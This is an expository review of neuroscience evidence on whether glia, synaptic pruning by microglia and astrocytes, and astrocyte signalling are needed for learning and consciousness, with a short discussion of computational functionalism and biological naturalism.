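# Whether biological processes beyond neuronal signalling are needed for learning and consciousness

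## Neurons, glia and what it means for a process to be needed

The human brain contains two broad classes of cell, neurons and glia, besides the cells of its blood vessels. Neurons carry brief electrical impulses and pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. Glia surround the neurons and do not fire such impulses, and biologists long regarded them mainly as support tissue. Neuroscientists built their standard account of learning on neurons and synapses, and engineers took a simplified version of it as the starting point for artificial neural networks.

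A living brain does more than pass signals between neurons. Glia send slow chemical signals, synapses and whole cells disappear while new ones form, and cells continually break down and rebuild their proteins. Researchers disagree about how much of this activity contributes to learning, and more sharply about whether any of it is required for consciousness, meaning subjective experience. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because "needed" can mean several things.

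### How neurons signal and how brains learn

The inside of a resting neuron is electrically negative compared with the outside, by about 60 millivolts according to StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work. Input from other cells can raise this voltage, which opens channels in the cell's membrane that let in sodium ions. Their positive charge raises the voltage further and so opens more channels. Potassium ions flowing out counteract this rise. Oxford University Press' *Threshold*, a supplement to a neuroscience textbook, defines the threshold for firing as the voltage at which the two currents balance. Just past that point, the feedback becomes self-sustaining and the neuron fires a full impulse, or action potential, regardless of how strong the input was. Potassium channels then bring the voltage back down, and a molecular pump maintains the ion concentrations that the next impulse depends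 on.

The impulse travels along the axon, the neuron's output fibre, and lets in calcium at the axon's end. The calcium causes small packets of a chemical transmitter to fuse with the membrane and release their contents. According to StatPearls, the gap to the next cell is under 50 nanometres wide, and the transmitter crosses it in microseconds. The transmitter then binds to receptors on the receiving neuron and moves it towards its threshold (at an excitatory synapse) or away from it (at an inhibitory one). At a smaller number of synapses, current passes directly from cell to cell.

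Connections differ greatly in strength. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a map of about a cubic millimetre of tissue that surgeons had removed from a woman with epilepsy. The map contains some 150 million synapses, about two thirds of them excitatory. In 96.5% of cases an axon made a single synapse with its target cell, but a few axons made about 50 with the same target.

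In the standard account, learning consists of changes in these strengths. Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a synapse grows stronger when the sending cell repeatedly helps to fire the receiving one. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* lists the later findings that led to the idea's acceptance. Bliss and Lømo showed that certain patterns of stimulation strengthen synapses for a long time (long-term potentiation), and Ito and Kano found a corresponding long-term weakening (long-term depression). Other groups saw synapses change when sea slugs learned and when rodents learned to fear a sound. A lasting change of this sort, caused by activity or experience, is called plasticity. An engram is the set of cells that change during learning and support recall when reactivated.

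*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* goes through four tests of this account that Martin and colleagues had proposed. Learning should leave detectable changes at synapses, preventing those changes should prevent learning, undoing them should erase the memory, and making the same changes in an untrained animal should create the memory. Researchers have often detected the changes, but by far the most evidence comes from experiments in which a treatment blocks both plasticity and learning. There is very little evidence for the last test, mimicry. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes one of the closer attempts, in which researchers stimulated the smell pathway in a set pattern together with inputs to a brain region that signals reward or aversion. The animals acquired an artificial memory, but it was a simple association, and the stimulation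 acted on groups of neurons rather than chosen synapses. The standard account therefore relies heavily on blocking experiments, and their limits matter for neurons as much as for glia.

### The main kinds of glia, and how many there are

Oligodendrocytes wrap axons in myelin, the insulation that speeds impulses. Astrocytes are branched cells that each contact many synapses. They supply neurons with growth factors and other signals, and they respond to signals from neurons largely through slow changes in their own internal calcium. Microglia are the brain's resident immune cells. They clear debris, and many researchers have credited them with removing synapses, though that claim is now in dispute.

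Older texts state that glia outnumber neurons ten to one, with a trillion glia to 100 billion neurons. Von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016), in *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells in the human brain*, traced how that claim arose and survived for half a century. It was corrected using the isotropic fractionator, a method that turns brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, marks the neuronal nuclei with an antibody, and estimates the totals from a small sample. This method gives fewer than 100 billion glia and a ratio of glia to neurons slightly below one to one. Von Bartheld and colleagues found that older microscope counts had also supported roughly equal numbers. *Neuroimmune communication*, a 2026 review, still puts glia at about 90% of the cells in the human central nervous system, in line with the old ratio.

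The usual modern totals, which *The uniqueness of the human brain* repeats, are 86 billion neurons and 84 billion other cells, most of them glia. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that the neuron figure comes from the brains of four men, so the average can only be placed between about 73 and 99 billion. The one other study he could find used the same method on five elderly women and implies a lower average, between 61 and 73 billion, for reasons nobody has explained.

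The ratio also changes a great deal from one piece of tissue to another.

| Tissue | Glia per neuron | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whole human brain | just under 1 | Von Bartheld and colleagues |
| Human temporal cortex with some white matter | 2.0 | Shapson-Coe and colleagues |
| Human temporal cortex, grey matter only | 1.5 | Plaza-Alonso and colleagues |
| Mouse somatosensory cortex, grey matter only | 0.4 | Plaza-Alonso and colleagues |

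White matter, the tissue under the cortex where myelinated axons run, is crowded with oligodendrocytes, so counts that include it find a higher proportion of glia. This probably explains why Jolivet (2023), in his talk *Simulating the Other Half of the Brain*, puts glia at 80% of cortical cells. Including the cerebellum has the opposite effect, since it has only 0.23 glia per neuron according to *Microglial regional heterogeneity and its role in the brain*. The two grey-matter figures come from Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026), who identified cells one by one in *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*. They warn against drawing functional conclusions from the contrast, since the two regions are not counterparts, but it is still worth remembering when results from mice, the usual animals in this research, are applied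 to people.

Most glia are oligodendrocytes. The sample of Shapson-Coe and colleagues contained 32,315 glia, including 20,139 oligodendrocytes, 5,474 astrocytes and about 2,500 cells that a classifier labelled as microglia. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports similar proportions for the whole neocortex, with women having on average 21 billion oligodendrocytes, 4.8 billion astrocytes and 1.8 billion microglia. Astrocytes and microglia, the glia that figure most in arguments about learning, are therefore scarcer than both oligodendrocytes and neurons. Cell counts are a poor guide to importance, though, because one astrocyte can reach a very large number of synapses, and a rare cell may do something that no other cell does.

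### Where neuronal signalling ends

Neuronal signalling means the impulses within neurons and the chemical or electrical messages that neurons pass at synapses. The standard account also includes changes in synaptic strength. It is useful to distinguish these from glial signalling, the removal of synapses, the death and replacement of cells, the turnover of molecules, and metabolism, although the boundary is not sharp.

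Neuromodulators such as dopamine and noradrenaline blur the line between neuronal signalling and other biological processes. Neurons release them, but they can spread well beyond the point of release and change the responses of many cells, including astrocytes, for seconds or minutes. Their release is neuronal signalling, but the astrocytes' response is not.

A neuron receives most of its input on branched fibres called dendrites, some of which produce local voltage spikes of their own. A single neuron can therefore do more than add up its inputs and compare the sum with a threshold. These spikes are electrical activity in a neuron, so they count as neuronal signalling, but many simple network models omit them. If such a model cannot explain learning, it may need more realistic neurons rather than glia.

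Gene expression, the process by which a cell reads its genes to make proteins, is harder to classify because signals trigger it. This report counts it as beyond neuronal signalling, even though it happens inside neurons, because it is chemistry within a cell and passes no message between cells. Lasting changes at synapses generally depend on new proteins, and drugs that stop protein production around the time of training often spare memory for the first hour or so but impair it the next day.

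The choice of boundary matters in practice because a connectome, a wiring diagram of neurons and their synapses, records only the neuronal side. Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026) presents new experiments on astrocytes as evidence that such diagrams leave out a layer of regulation. Even if they do, we still have to ask in what sense a learning system needs that layer.

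### Four senses of "needed"

When someone claims that learning needs a certain process, the claim may be any of these:

1. A brain needs the process to stay alive.
2. Animals of a given species need it to learn normally.
3. A system needs it unless something else does the same job.
4. Any possible system needs it.

Blood supply is an example. If it stops, a person loses consciousness within seconds and brain cells begin to die within minutes, so a human brain needs blood to survive and to learn. But researchers routinely keep slices of rodent brain working without blood, in a salt solution with oxygen and glucose. The solution replaces blood well enough for the neurons to fire and for their synapses to undergo long-term potentiation. A computer program can learn chess without blood or any replacement for it, so not every learning system needs blood.

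A computer can learn without blood, but it still needs electricity, as every physical learning system needs some source of energy. The more broadly a biological process's job is described, the more likely it is that all learning systems need that job done, and the less the claim has to do with biology. Claims about glia can become broader in the same way. The claim that learning needs microglia is much stronger than the claim that it needs some way to weaken or remove connections, which a few lines of code might provide.

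"Any possible system" also has a stricter and a looser reading. *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness* calls X logically necessary for Y if Y is logically impossible without X, as being a bachelor is without being unmarried. Someone who holds that experience requires a living body could make the weaker claim that the laws of nature require one, even though imagining experience without a living body involves no contradiction.

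A further distinction, between enabling and constitutive conditions, applies to all four senses. An enabling condition must be in place for a process to run but is not part of it, whereas a constitutive condition is part of the process itself. Blood supply enables learning. On the standard account, changes in synaptic strength constitute learning, at least in brains. The dispute over astrocytes, microglia and other candidates is largely about whether they are enabling or constitutive conditions.

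### What removal, activation and substitution can show

Removal experiments destroy or block a process and look for a deficit. They give direct evidence about whether the species tested needs that process for survival or normal learning. They do not show that the process did the computing, because removing a condition that merely enables computation also produces a deficit. For example, a mouse with poor circulation to the brain would do badly in a maze, even though its arteries do not store the route. An animal may also fail because it is ill, sleepy or slow to move, because it developed abnormally, or because the procedure damaged something else.

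The absence of a deficit is not decisive either. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that several studies had concluded was unnecessary for retrieving a memory, although activating cells there can be enough to trigger retrieval. The paper concludes that a region that looks dispensable is dispensable under specific conditions. The region might be needed for another task, or in a brain with less time to compensate.

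Correlation is weaker evidence than either result. Blood flow rises in active brain regions, closely enough for researchers to use it in brain scans as a sign of mental work, but it is only an enabling condition. *Methodological Problems on the Way to Integrative Human Neuroscience* ranks correlates, which only coincide in time with a mental state, below conditions that the state cannot occur without.

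In activation experiments, researchers switch a process on and test whether learning or recall follows. If it does, the process is sufficient given everything else in that brain, including the blood supply and all the neurons downstream. The process may still be unnecessary, since another route may lead to the same behaviour. Activation can also show whether the details of the process matter, which removal cannot. If stimulating one group of cells brings back one memory and stimulating another group brings back a different one, the cells carry information about what the animal learned. More blood might improve recall in general, but it would not replace the memory of one room with that of another. This specificity is probably the best available evidence that a process is constitutive, although it is not proof.

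Substitution experiments test the third sense of "needed" most directly, by replacing the process with something else that should do the same job. For example, a brain slice is kept in a salt solution that takes the place of blood. If learning survives the substitution, the original material was not essential. If learning fails, the result is ambiguous, because the substitute may have done the job badly.

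Experiments on animals cannot establish that every possible system needs a given biological process to learn or be conscious, but one counterexample would refute that claim. For learning, a counterexample is easy to recognise, because researchers can measure a machine's performance before and after training. There is no agreed measure of consciousness for machines, so people argue from general views about what experience depends on.

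### Two views of consciousness

Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever material carries them out. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes it from functionalism in general, which ties mental states to the roles they play but does not require those roles to be computational. Much work on AI assumes computational functionalism. For example, *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) notes that Butlin, Long and colleagues assumed it, without arguing for it, when they drew up their list of fourteen indicators of consciousness.

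Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems and not on computation alone. On this view, a computer that reproduced every computation in a brain could still lack experience. Defenders of the view disagree about which properties matter.

Computational functionalists can accept that a human brain needs glia and metabolism to be conscious, provided these help run the computation or form part of it, but they deny that every conscious system needs this living material. Biological naturalists hold that something about life is needed for experience itself. Views on machine consciousness do not divide exactly along these lines. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that one can reject computational functionalism and still accept conscious digital systems, if their hardware meets conditions that do not quite count as computational.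 According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, the neuropsychologist Mark Solms endorses computational functionalism but argues that functions fundamental to life are crucial for consciousness.

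## Removal of synapses by glia

A young brain forms surplus synapses, which it loses as its circuits mature. This loss, called synaptic pruning, changes which neurons can influence one another, so it bears on learning more directly than blood supply does. Over the past two decades, many researchers have come to attribute much of this pruning to glia, especially microglia.

Glia might select which synapses are removed. They would then help determine what a circuit computes, and would arguably be a constitutive part of its development. Alternatively, neurons' own activity might determine which synapses survive, with glia only clearing away the rest. In that case glia would be an enabling condition, and any other means of removing the synapses could replace them.

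### How complement could mark a synapse

The best-studied case is the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus that carries signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. In a newborn mouse, axons from the two eyes end in the same parts of the relay. O'Keeffe, Booker and colleagues (2025) found in *Typical development of synaptic and neuronal properties can proceed without microglia* that the two sets of axons still overlapped four days after birth but had sorted into separate zones by day ten.

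The proposed mechanism relies on complement, a group of immune proteins that mark bacteria and dying cells for disposal. Neurons first form too many synapses, some of which carry weaker signals than their neighbours. A complement protein called C1q attaches to these weaker synapses and starts a chain of reactions that deposits another protein, C3, on them. Microglia have a receptor for C3, called CR3. When this receptor binds to the C3 on a synapse, the microglial cell engulfs and digests the synapse. The unmarked synapses remain and grow stronger, until each part of the relay receives input from one eye. It is still unclear why C1q attaches to weak synapses rather than stronger ones.

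The Transmitter's *Microglia’s pruning function called into question* traces the idea that microglia prune synapses to 2005, when live imaging in adult mice showed that supposedly resting microglia constantly extend their branches and probe the surrounding tissue. In 2007, Beth Stevens, then in Ben Barres's laboratory at Stanford, and her colleagues reported that complement proteins mark surplus synapses in the developing visual system. In mice that lacked C1q or C3, the inputs from the two eyes did not separate properly.

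In 2011, Rosa Paolicelli and colleagues studied the hippocampus in mice without CX3CR1, a receptor through which microglia detect a chemical signal from neurons. These mice had fewer microglia for a few weeks, and at 15 days old their neurons had extra dendritic spines, the small outgrowths that receive most excitatory synapses. In 2012, Dori Schafer, Stevens and colleagues found pieces of retinal axons inside microglia in the lateral geniculate nucleus. They found less of this material in mice that lacked CR3.

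All this work relied on mice that lacked a gene in every cell, and O'Keeffe and colleagues point out that these genes have other functions. Complement affects how immature neurons multiply and migrate, and both complement and CX3CR1 affect metabolism and blood vessels. Mice without CX3CR1 still have microglia, but these have an abnormal shape and response, and a malfunctioning cell may do harm that a missing cell would not. The findings also don't support a single mechanism, because the inputs from the two eyes separate normally in mice without CX3CR1.

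### Mice without microglia

A more direct test is to remove the microglia. In 2024, Brown and colleagues, in Aaron McGee's laboratory at the University of Arizona, did this by giving mice PLX5622 from 14 days after birth. The drug blocks CSF1R, a receptor that microglia need to survive. According to O'Keeffe and colleagues' summary of the results, visual signalling and the responses of neurons in the visual cortex were normal. Ocular dominance plasticity, in which cortical neurons come to respond more to one eye when the other stays shut, was also intact. McGee told The Transmitter that microglia carry out immune surveillance and do not sculpt brain circuits.

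His conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The inputs to the lateral geniculate nucleus have already separated by day 14, so starting the drug then cannot show what microglia did beforehand. Schafer also pointed out that McGee's team had not examined that region, where she and Stevens had found their evidence. Marie-Ève Tremblay of the University of Victoria objected that the drug leaves dead microglia throughout the brain, which could affect many other cells.

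Drugs of this class have side effects. Basilico, Ferrucci and colleagues (2022), in *What microglia depletion approaches tell us about the role of microglia*, list a loss of the cells that give rise to oligodendrocytes, weaker coupling between astrocytes, and long-term changes in the bone marrow and blood. But side effects are a better reason to doubt a deficit than to doubt a normal result, because to explain the normal result Brown and colleagues saw, the side effects would have to hide or repair whatever damage the loss of microglia had caused.

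Using mice born without microglia avoids both removing the cells late and leaving dead ones behind. Researchers made these mice by deleting a short stretch of DNA that the CSF1R gene needs to work in microglia, so the cells never form. The mice have normal body and brain weights and keep some of the other immune cells that depend on CSF1R.

Surala, Soso-Zdravkovic and colleagues counted synapses in the hippocampus of mice that lacked microglia throughout life (*Lifelong absence of microglia alters hippocampal glutamatergic networks*, 2024). The mice were 6 to 10 weeks old, an age when pruning there is largely over. If microglia normally removed many synapses, these mice should have had more than usual. They had the usual number, and their spine density was also normal (eight mice without microglia, compared with seven littermates).

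O'Keeffe and colleagues examined earlier ages and chose the circuits in which other researchers had reported a role for microglia. They set their group sizes to detect effects as large as those in the earlier papers. None of the measurements below differed significantly between the two groups.

| Measurement | Age in days | Mice with microglia | Mice without microglia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spine density, hippocampus | 14 | 11–12 | 7–10 |
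| Spine density, hippocampus | 28 | 9 | 8–9 |
| Rate and size of currents from single packets of transmitter, hippocampus | 14 | 16 | 11 |
| Rate and size of currents from single packets of transmitter, hippocampus | 28 | 16 | 17 |
| Separation of inputs from the two eyes, lateral geniculate nucleus | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Rate and size of spontaneous excitatory currents, touch area of the cortex | 14 | 13 | 12 |

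Long-term potentiation and long-term depression were also normal in the hippocampus at 14 days. O'Keeffe and colleagues found no genes whose activity had changed significantly in cortical neurons, and about ten out of more than 13,000 in astrocytes.

The result from the visual relay is especially hard to reconcile with the complement account. The brains of these mice contained over 95% less of the messenger RNA for C1q, which implies that microglia are its main source in the brain. Mice that lack C1q altogether reportedly fail to separate the inputs from their two eyes, yet these mice separated them with almost none. Perhaps a trace of C1q is enough, or some reaches the brain from the blood. Alternatively, the earlier deficit may have come from something peculiar to the strain of mouse or to how the researchers measured overlap.

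These brains do have some abnormalities. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite a study that found a temporary cavity at one boundary of the developing cortex, and The Transmitter describes unusual calcium deposits, particularly in the thalamus. Surala and colleagues found that stimulating one of the main pathways within the hippocampus produced much smaller currents than usual, even though the number of synapses was normal. The receiving neurons also needed more current to fire.

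O'Keeffe and colleagues saw no such change in firing. They argue that the other group's current steps of 25 picoamperes were coarse, given that a cell fires at around 50. The weaker transmission is harder to dismiss, but mice without microglia were as good as their littermates at telling a new object from a familiar one, the only kind of memory that Surala and colleagues tested.

### Whether other cells take over

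Stevens and Schafer responded to the Edinburgh findings in a joint statement to The Transmitter, suggesting that other cells might take over the pruning when microglia are absent, possibly using the same complement proteins. The near absence of C1q counts against the use of those proteins, but other cells could prune synapses in other ways.

Astrocytes are the obvious candidates for removing synapses when microglia are absent. Chung, Barres and colleagues reported in 2013 that astrocytes engulf synapses through the receptors MEGF10 and MERTK, and that mice lacking these receptors keep too many synapses in the lateral geniculate nucleus. In mice without microglia, Surala and colleagues found that hippocampal astrocytes had more MEGF10 than usual at about three weeks of age and contained more synaptic protein. O'Keeffe and colleagues found no extra uptake in the same region at two weeks. Both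 results may be right, since the mice were different ages. But extra uptake at three weeks cannot explain how the inputs from the two eyes had separated by day ten.

Neurons may need little help from glia to prune their connections. *Activity-dependent synaptic competition and dendrite pruning in developing mitral cells* (Imai, 2025) explains how the neurons that relay smell signals prune their own dendrites. A young mitral cell sends dendrites to several clusters of incoming axons, and within about a week of birth it keeps only one. Strong input to a dendrite activates its NMDA receptors, which respond to the transmitter glutamate, and these protect the dendrite by suppressing a protein called RhoA nearby. The same input raises the voltage of the whole cell, which activates RhoA in the other dendrites and makes them retract. Deleting the NMDA receptors prevents the pruning, and adding extra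 RhoA restores it.

In Imai's account, glia do not have to determine which connections are removed, although they might still clear the debris. He describes similar competition in the cerebellum and where nerves meet muscles, so it is not unique to mitral cells. It is less certain that the same chemistry operates in every circuit.

Microglia could still prune synapses in a normal brain if something else compensates for their absence in mice born without them. But if that substitute is good enough to leave the visual relay and the hippocampus looking normal, then microglia are not needed for those results, even in mice.

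Stevens and Schafer also suggested that microglia both build and remove synapses, so the two effects might cancel out when the cells are absent. This could explain a normal synapse count, but it fits poorly with the orderly separation of inputs from the two eyes, which depends on the right synapses surviving. Their stronger argument was that microglia might matter when a circuit has to adjust to a sudden loss of input, which the undisturbed mice never faced. In a 2019 study, Schafer's team saw microglia prune synapses in the touch area of the cortex only after the researchers removed the animals' whiskers.

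Genetic background is another possible reason for the conflict. O'Keeffe and colleagues used mice of mixed background. About two thirds of it came from C57BL/6J, a common laboratory strain, and most of the rest from a strain called CBA. Hume and Irvine (2026), in *CSF1R-related leukoencephalopathy*, explain that C57BL/6J mice with CSF1R mutations are unusually likely to die around birth and to accumulate fluid in the brain. Breeding the mutation into C57BL/6J mice would allow a cleaner comparison with older studies, but might make the animals too ill for the results to be interpretable.

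### The missing footage

By 2024, nobody had filmed microglia engulfing a whole synapse, which should be possible if they do so regularly. Laetitia Weinhard tried for five years during her doctorate, and filmed microglia swarming around synapses in the developing hippocampus of mice. She told The Transmitter that they occasionally nibbled at the sending side of a synapse but never engulfed a whole one. She often saw dendrites near microglia sprouting thin extensions of the kind that can become spines.

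Many papers rely instead on still images in which specks of synaptic protein appear to lie inside microglia. Weinhard argues that light microscopes resolve depth too poorly to establish this, because a speck just above or below the cell looks as if it were inside. Measurements of synaptic material inside astrocytes are open to similar doubts. Even when a speck is inside, the image cannot show whether the cell selected a working synapse for removal or disposed of one that the neurons had already dismantled.

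Newer work suggests that astrocytes and microglia together select which synapses to remove. Duke University School of Medicine's *How to build a brain* describes experiments by Juan Ramirez, Cagla Eroglu and colleagues on axons that run from the thalamus to the visual cortex in mice 12 to 14 days old, when the eyes begin to open. Astrocytes release Hevin, a protein already known to help build synapses there. Synapses rich in Hevin survived and those with little Hevin disappeared, but when the team removed microglia genetically, the synapses were not eliminated.

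The group first expected Hevin to protect synapses by making microglia less active. In a dish, however, purified Hevin made microglia more likely to engulf material. Ramirez and Eroglu explained this by finding that Hevin exists in two forms. The intact protein stabilises synapses, whereas a version cut in two binds to TLR4, a receptor on microglia, and makes these cells better at breaking synapses down.

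This finding is compatible with most of the negative results. Brown and colleagues began their drug treatment at day 14, perhaps too late to affect this episode, and O'Keeffe and colleagues studied other regions. If the Duke account is right, astrocytes do much more than dispose of waste, because they supply a signal that distinguishes one synapse from another. How far astrocytes determine which synapses are removed depends on what cuts the protein at some synapses but not others. If neuronal activity controls the cutting, it would determine the selection and the glia would carry it out.

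### Microglia and the building of synapses

Microglia may also help synapses form, but the debate over pruning has drawn attention away from this possibility. In *Microglia regulate nucleus accumbens synaptic development and circuit function*, Gongwer, Etienne and colleagues (2026) used the same line of microglia-free mice but studied the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation and in avoiding threats. Microglia there normally reach nearly twice their adult density in the second and third weeks after birth.

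Mice without microglia had too few synapses, but they should have had too many if these extra microglia were pruning. Currents from single packets of transmitter arrived less often in these mice, most clearly at about three weeks, and microscopy at that age (three mice in each group) showed fewer excitatory synapses and a normal number of inhibitory ones.

By adulthood, most synaptic measurements had caught up, but behaviour still differed. Gongwer and colleagues trained five mice without microglia and eight controls to step onto a platform when a tone warned of a shock to the feet. The mice without microglia learned more quickly to avoid the shock. The next day, when the tone sounded without a shock, they took longer to reach the platform and spent less time on it. They froze as much as the controls, so they had probably not forgotten that the tone meant danger. In recordings from other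 animals, activity in the nucleus accumbens rose as control mice stepped onto the platform, but did not rise in mice without microglia.

To test whether the early weeks were responsible, the group injected a substance that kills microglia into the nucleus accumbens of ordinary mice at day ten. Large patches of the region had lost their microglia by day 15, but the cells had returned by day 21. These mice also had fewer excitatory synaptic currents at three weeks. As adults they too learned avoidance quickly and showed signs of anxiety, but on the following day they used the platform as much as the controls.

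A brief absence of microglia in infancy can therefore have a lasting effect on how a mouse learns to avoid threats. The poor performance on the second day needs another explanation, such as the lack of microglia in adulthood or in other parts of the brain. Both results come from groups of five to eight animals and need repeating, but they make it risky to generalise from the normal hippocampus, especially since the two studies used the same line of mice.

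### Forgetting and learning after the synapses have formed

Removing synapses could also matter for learning in a mature brain, most obviously by erasing old memories. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2020 in adult mice that had learned to fear a particular place. After several weeks, ordinary mice had partly forgotten the fear, but mice whose microglia had been removed still remembered it well, and more of the hippocampal cells that had been active during their training became active again.

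The group then left the microglia in place and gave only the engram cells a protein that blocks complement. This also reduced forgetting. This is better evidence than the removal experiment because it leaves the rest of the brain untouched and links the effect to the cells that hold the memory. The effect did not depend entirely on newly born neurons, another proposed cause of forgetting.

Young animals forget much faster than adults, which is known as infantile amnesia. In *Microglial activity during postnatal development is required for infantile amnesia in mice*, Stewart, Zielke and colleagues (2026) trained mice to fear a box at 17 days of age. The mice had lost most of this fear by 25 days of age, whereas adults remembered over the same interval. The researchers then gave 21 young mice minocycline, an antibiotic that dampens microglial activity, and compared them with 21 untreated mice.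 Both groups remembered the box after one day, but after eight days the treated mice froze much more in it than the untreated mice. The treated mice did not freeze more in a different box, so the drug had preserved a specific memory rather than made them generally fearful.

Minocycline has effects beyond microglia, and in this experiment it also reduced the lattices of protein that form around some neurons as circuits mature. Stewart and colleagues therefore tried a more selective drug that blocks CX3CR1, with eight or nine mice in each group, and the memory again lasted. In the amygdala, a region important for fear, minocycline increased the number of engram cells and the share that became active again during recall. These results link microglia to the loss of early memories, but they do not establish that the microglia acted by removing synapses, since either drug could alter other signals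 between microglia and neurons.

In all these experiments, the animals learned normally and kept the memory for longer. Gongwer and colleagues describe the same pattern in the wider literature on adult mice, where loss of microglia leaves recent fear memories intact and strengthens old ones. They add, however, that findings on microglia and associative learning conflict. So mice may need microglia to forget at the usual rate, but they can learn to fear a place without them. Forgetting may well be useful, for example by letting an animal drop lessons that no longer apply, but an artificial system can lose old information in many other ways.

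Motor learning is the main exception. In 2013 Parkhurst and colleagues engineered mice so that a toxin would kill their microglia. Without microglia, the mice did worse on several learning tasks and formed fewer new spines in the motor cortex when they practised a new movement. Deleting only the microglia's gene for BDNF, a growth factor that helps synapses form and strengthen, had much the same effect.

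Killing microglia with a toxin is the weak part of this evidence. Basilico and colleagues note that this activates astrocytes and increases inflammatory signals, and that some groups have seen neurons die and synapses degenerate in such mice, which has not happened with drugs like PLX5622. The BDNF experiment avoids this problem because the microglia stay alive. But it depends on the genetic change being confined to microglia, and Basilico and colleagues warn that these tools sometimes affect other brain cells too. Neurons also make BDNF, in larger amounts, so even if the finding holds, it may reflect a shortage of a growth factor rather than a computation that only microglia can perform.

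The evidence on astrocytes and adult learning comes from removing a receptor rather than the cells. Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that deleting MEGF10 from the astrocytes of adult mice left the hippocampus with too many excitatory synapses, many of which worked poorly. Long-term potentiation was impaired and the mice formed weaker memories. The failure to remove synapses appears to harm learning itself, so this study is better evidence that normal learning in mice requires pruning than most of the work on microglia. The study does not establish whether astrocytes pick out the faulty synapses or whether the synapses first become faulty independently of the astrocytes.

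### People born without microglia

A few people have no microglia because neither copy of their CSF1R gene works. *Microglial replacement therapy* (Han, Sarlus and colleagues, 2020) mentions an infant with such mutations who died at ten months. Hume and Irvine describe siblings with severe brain malformations and abnormally dense bones. The siblings' parents, who each had one faulty copy, were healthy.

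Other mutations cause disease even when only one copy of the gene is affected, probably because the faulty protein interferes with the normal one. According to Han and colleagues, this form begins at age 43 on average, with a range of 10 to 78. Patients develop dementia, personality changes and difficulty moving, and survive about five to seven years on average. At autopsy they have roughly half the usual number of microglia, but nobody knows how many they had before they fell ill.

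People evidently need CSF1R for a healthy brain, but mutations in the gene cause such widespread damage that it is hard to tell whether people need microglia to prune synapses. In the adult disease, myelin and axons break down across the white matter, astrocytes multiply and oligodendrocytes malfunction. Loss of both gene copies also impairs immune cells elsewhere in the body and the cells that break down old bone. Han and colleagues add that some neurons may use CSF1R, so the mutations could harm them directly, but Hume and Irvine conclude from more recent data that only microglia and related immune cells use it.

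Hume and Irvine report that animals without microglia generally develop normally after birth and show damage resembling the human disease only as they age, and that none of the animal models reproduces the severe disability seen in patients. Transplanted microglia can protect the mice. These findings suggest that microglia are essential for maintaining the brain, whatever they contribute to wiring it. The difference between species could mean that human development depends on microglia and mouse development does not, or only that the human mutations disable more kinds of cell than the deletion in the mice. A child whose white matter is malformed or degenerating would have trouble learning even if every synapse had been pruned correctly.

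## Astrocyte signalling in learning and memory

Astrocytes can also affect learning without removing any synapses. They respond to the transmitters that neurons release, and they release or take up chemicals that change how well nearby synapses work. Researchers disagree about how much of this happens in a healthy brain, and about whether astrocytes store part of a memory or only modulate the neurons that store it.

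Modulating neurons could still be a constitutive part of learning. If astrocytes help determine which memories last, they contribute more to learning than blood vessels do, even if the details of each memory are stored elsewhere.

### The three-part synapse

At many synapses, a thin branch of an astrocyte lies close to both the sending and receiving neurons. In 1999, Araque and colleagues proposed treating the astrocyte as a working part of the synapse, and called the arrangement the tripartite (three-part) synapse. *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity* (Yamamoto and Takano, 2025) reviews the proposed mechanism.

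When the sending neuron releases glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, some of it escapes from the synapse and binds to receptors on the astrocyte. The astrocyte then makes a small molecule called IP3, which opens channels in the cell's internal calcium stores. The most common of these channels in astrocytes is IP3R2. The calcium that flows out may cause the astrocyte to release its own transmitters, a process called gliotransmission.

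An astrocyte's effect on a synapse depends on which transmitter it releases. D-serine binds to NMDA receptors alongside glutamate, which helps start long-term potentiation. ATP, which cells use as fuel, acts as a signal outside them. Enzymes there convert it into adenosine, which can make the sending neuron release less transmitter. Yamamoto and Takano describe work by Covelo and Araque in which a single astrocyte could have opposite effects. After about a second of neuronal activity, the astrocyte released glutamate and briefly strengthened the synapses. After 30 to 90 seconds of activity, the synapses first grew stronger, then weakened as ATP and adenosine built up.

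Astrocytes also take up glutamate and potassium after neurons fire, which limits how far a signal spreads and how long it lasts. *Astrocytes as Active Participants in Memory* (Asher and Goshen, 2025) cites a study of mice that had learned to fear a box where they had been shocked. Astrocyte branches in the hippocampus pulled back from the synapses, glutamate spread further, and the mice expressed the fear memory more strongly.

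Astrocytes also receive noradrenaline from neurons in the brainstem, many of them in a small cluster called the locus coeruleus. These neurons release it across much of the brain when something important or alarming happens. Astrocytes have two main kinds of receptor for it. Alpha-1 receptors raise calcium inside the cell, and beta receptors raise cAMP, another internal messenger, which can change gene activity.

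### Seconds, minutes and days

A neuron's impulse lasts about a millisecond. Calcium in a single fine branch of an astrocyte can rise and fall within a second, but many astrocyte signals last far longer. Chen, Duque and colleagues studied these longer signals in zebrafish larvae (*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, 2025), and Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues studied them in mice (*The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, 2025).

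| Change in astrocytes | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium rise in one fine branch | hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | Yamamoto and Takano |
| Calcium rise across the hindbrain after a failed swim, zebrafish | tens of seconds | Chen and colleagues |
| cAMP rise in the amygdala after a foot shock, mouse | about two minutes | Dewa and colleagues |
| Increased activity of the gene for a beta receptor after fear training, mouse | at least three days, gone by day 14 | Dewa and colleagues |

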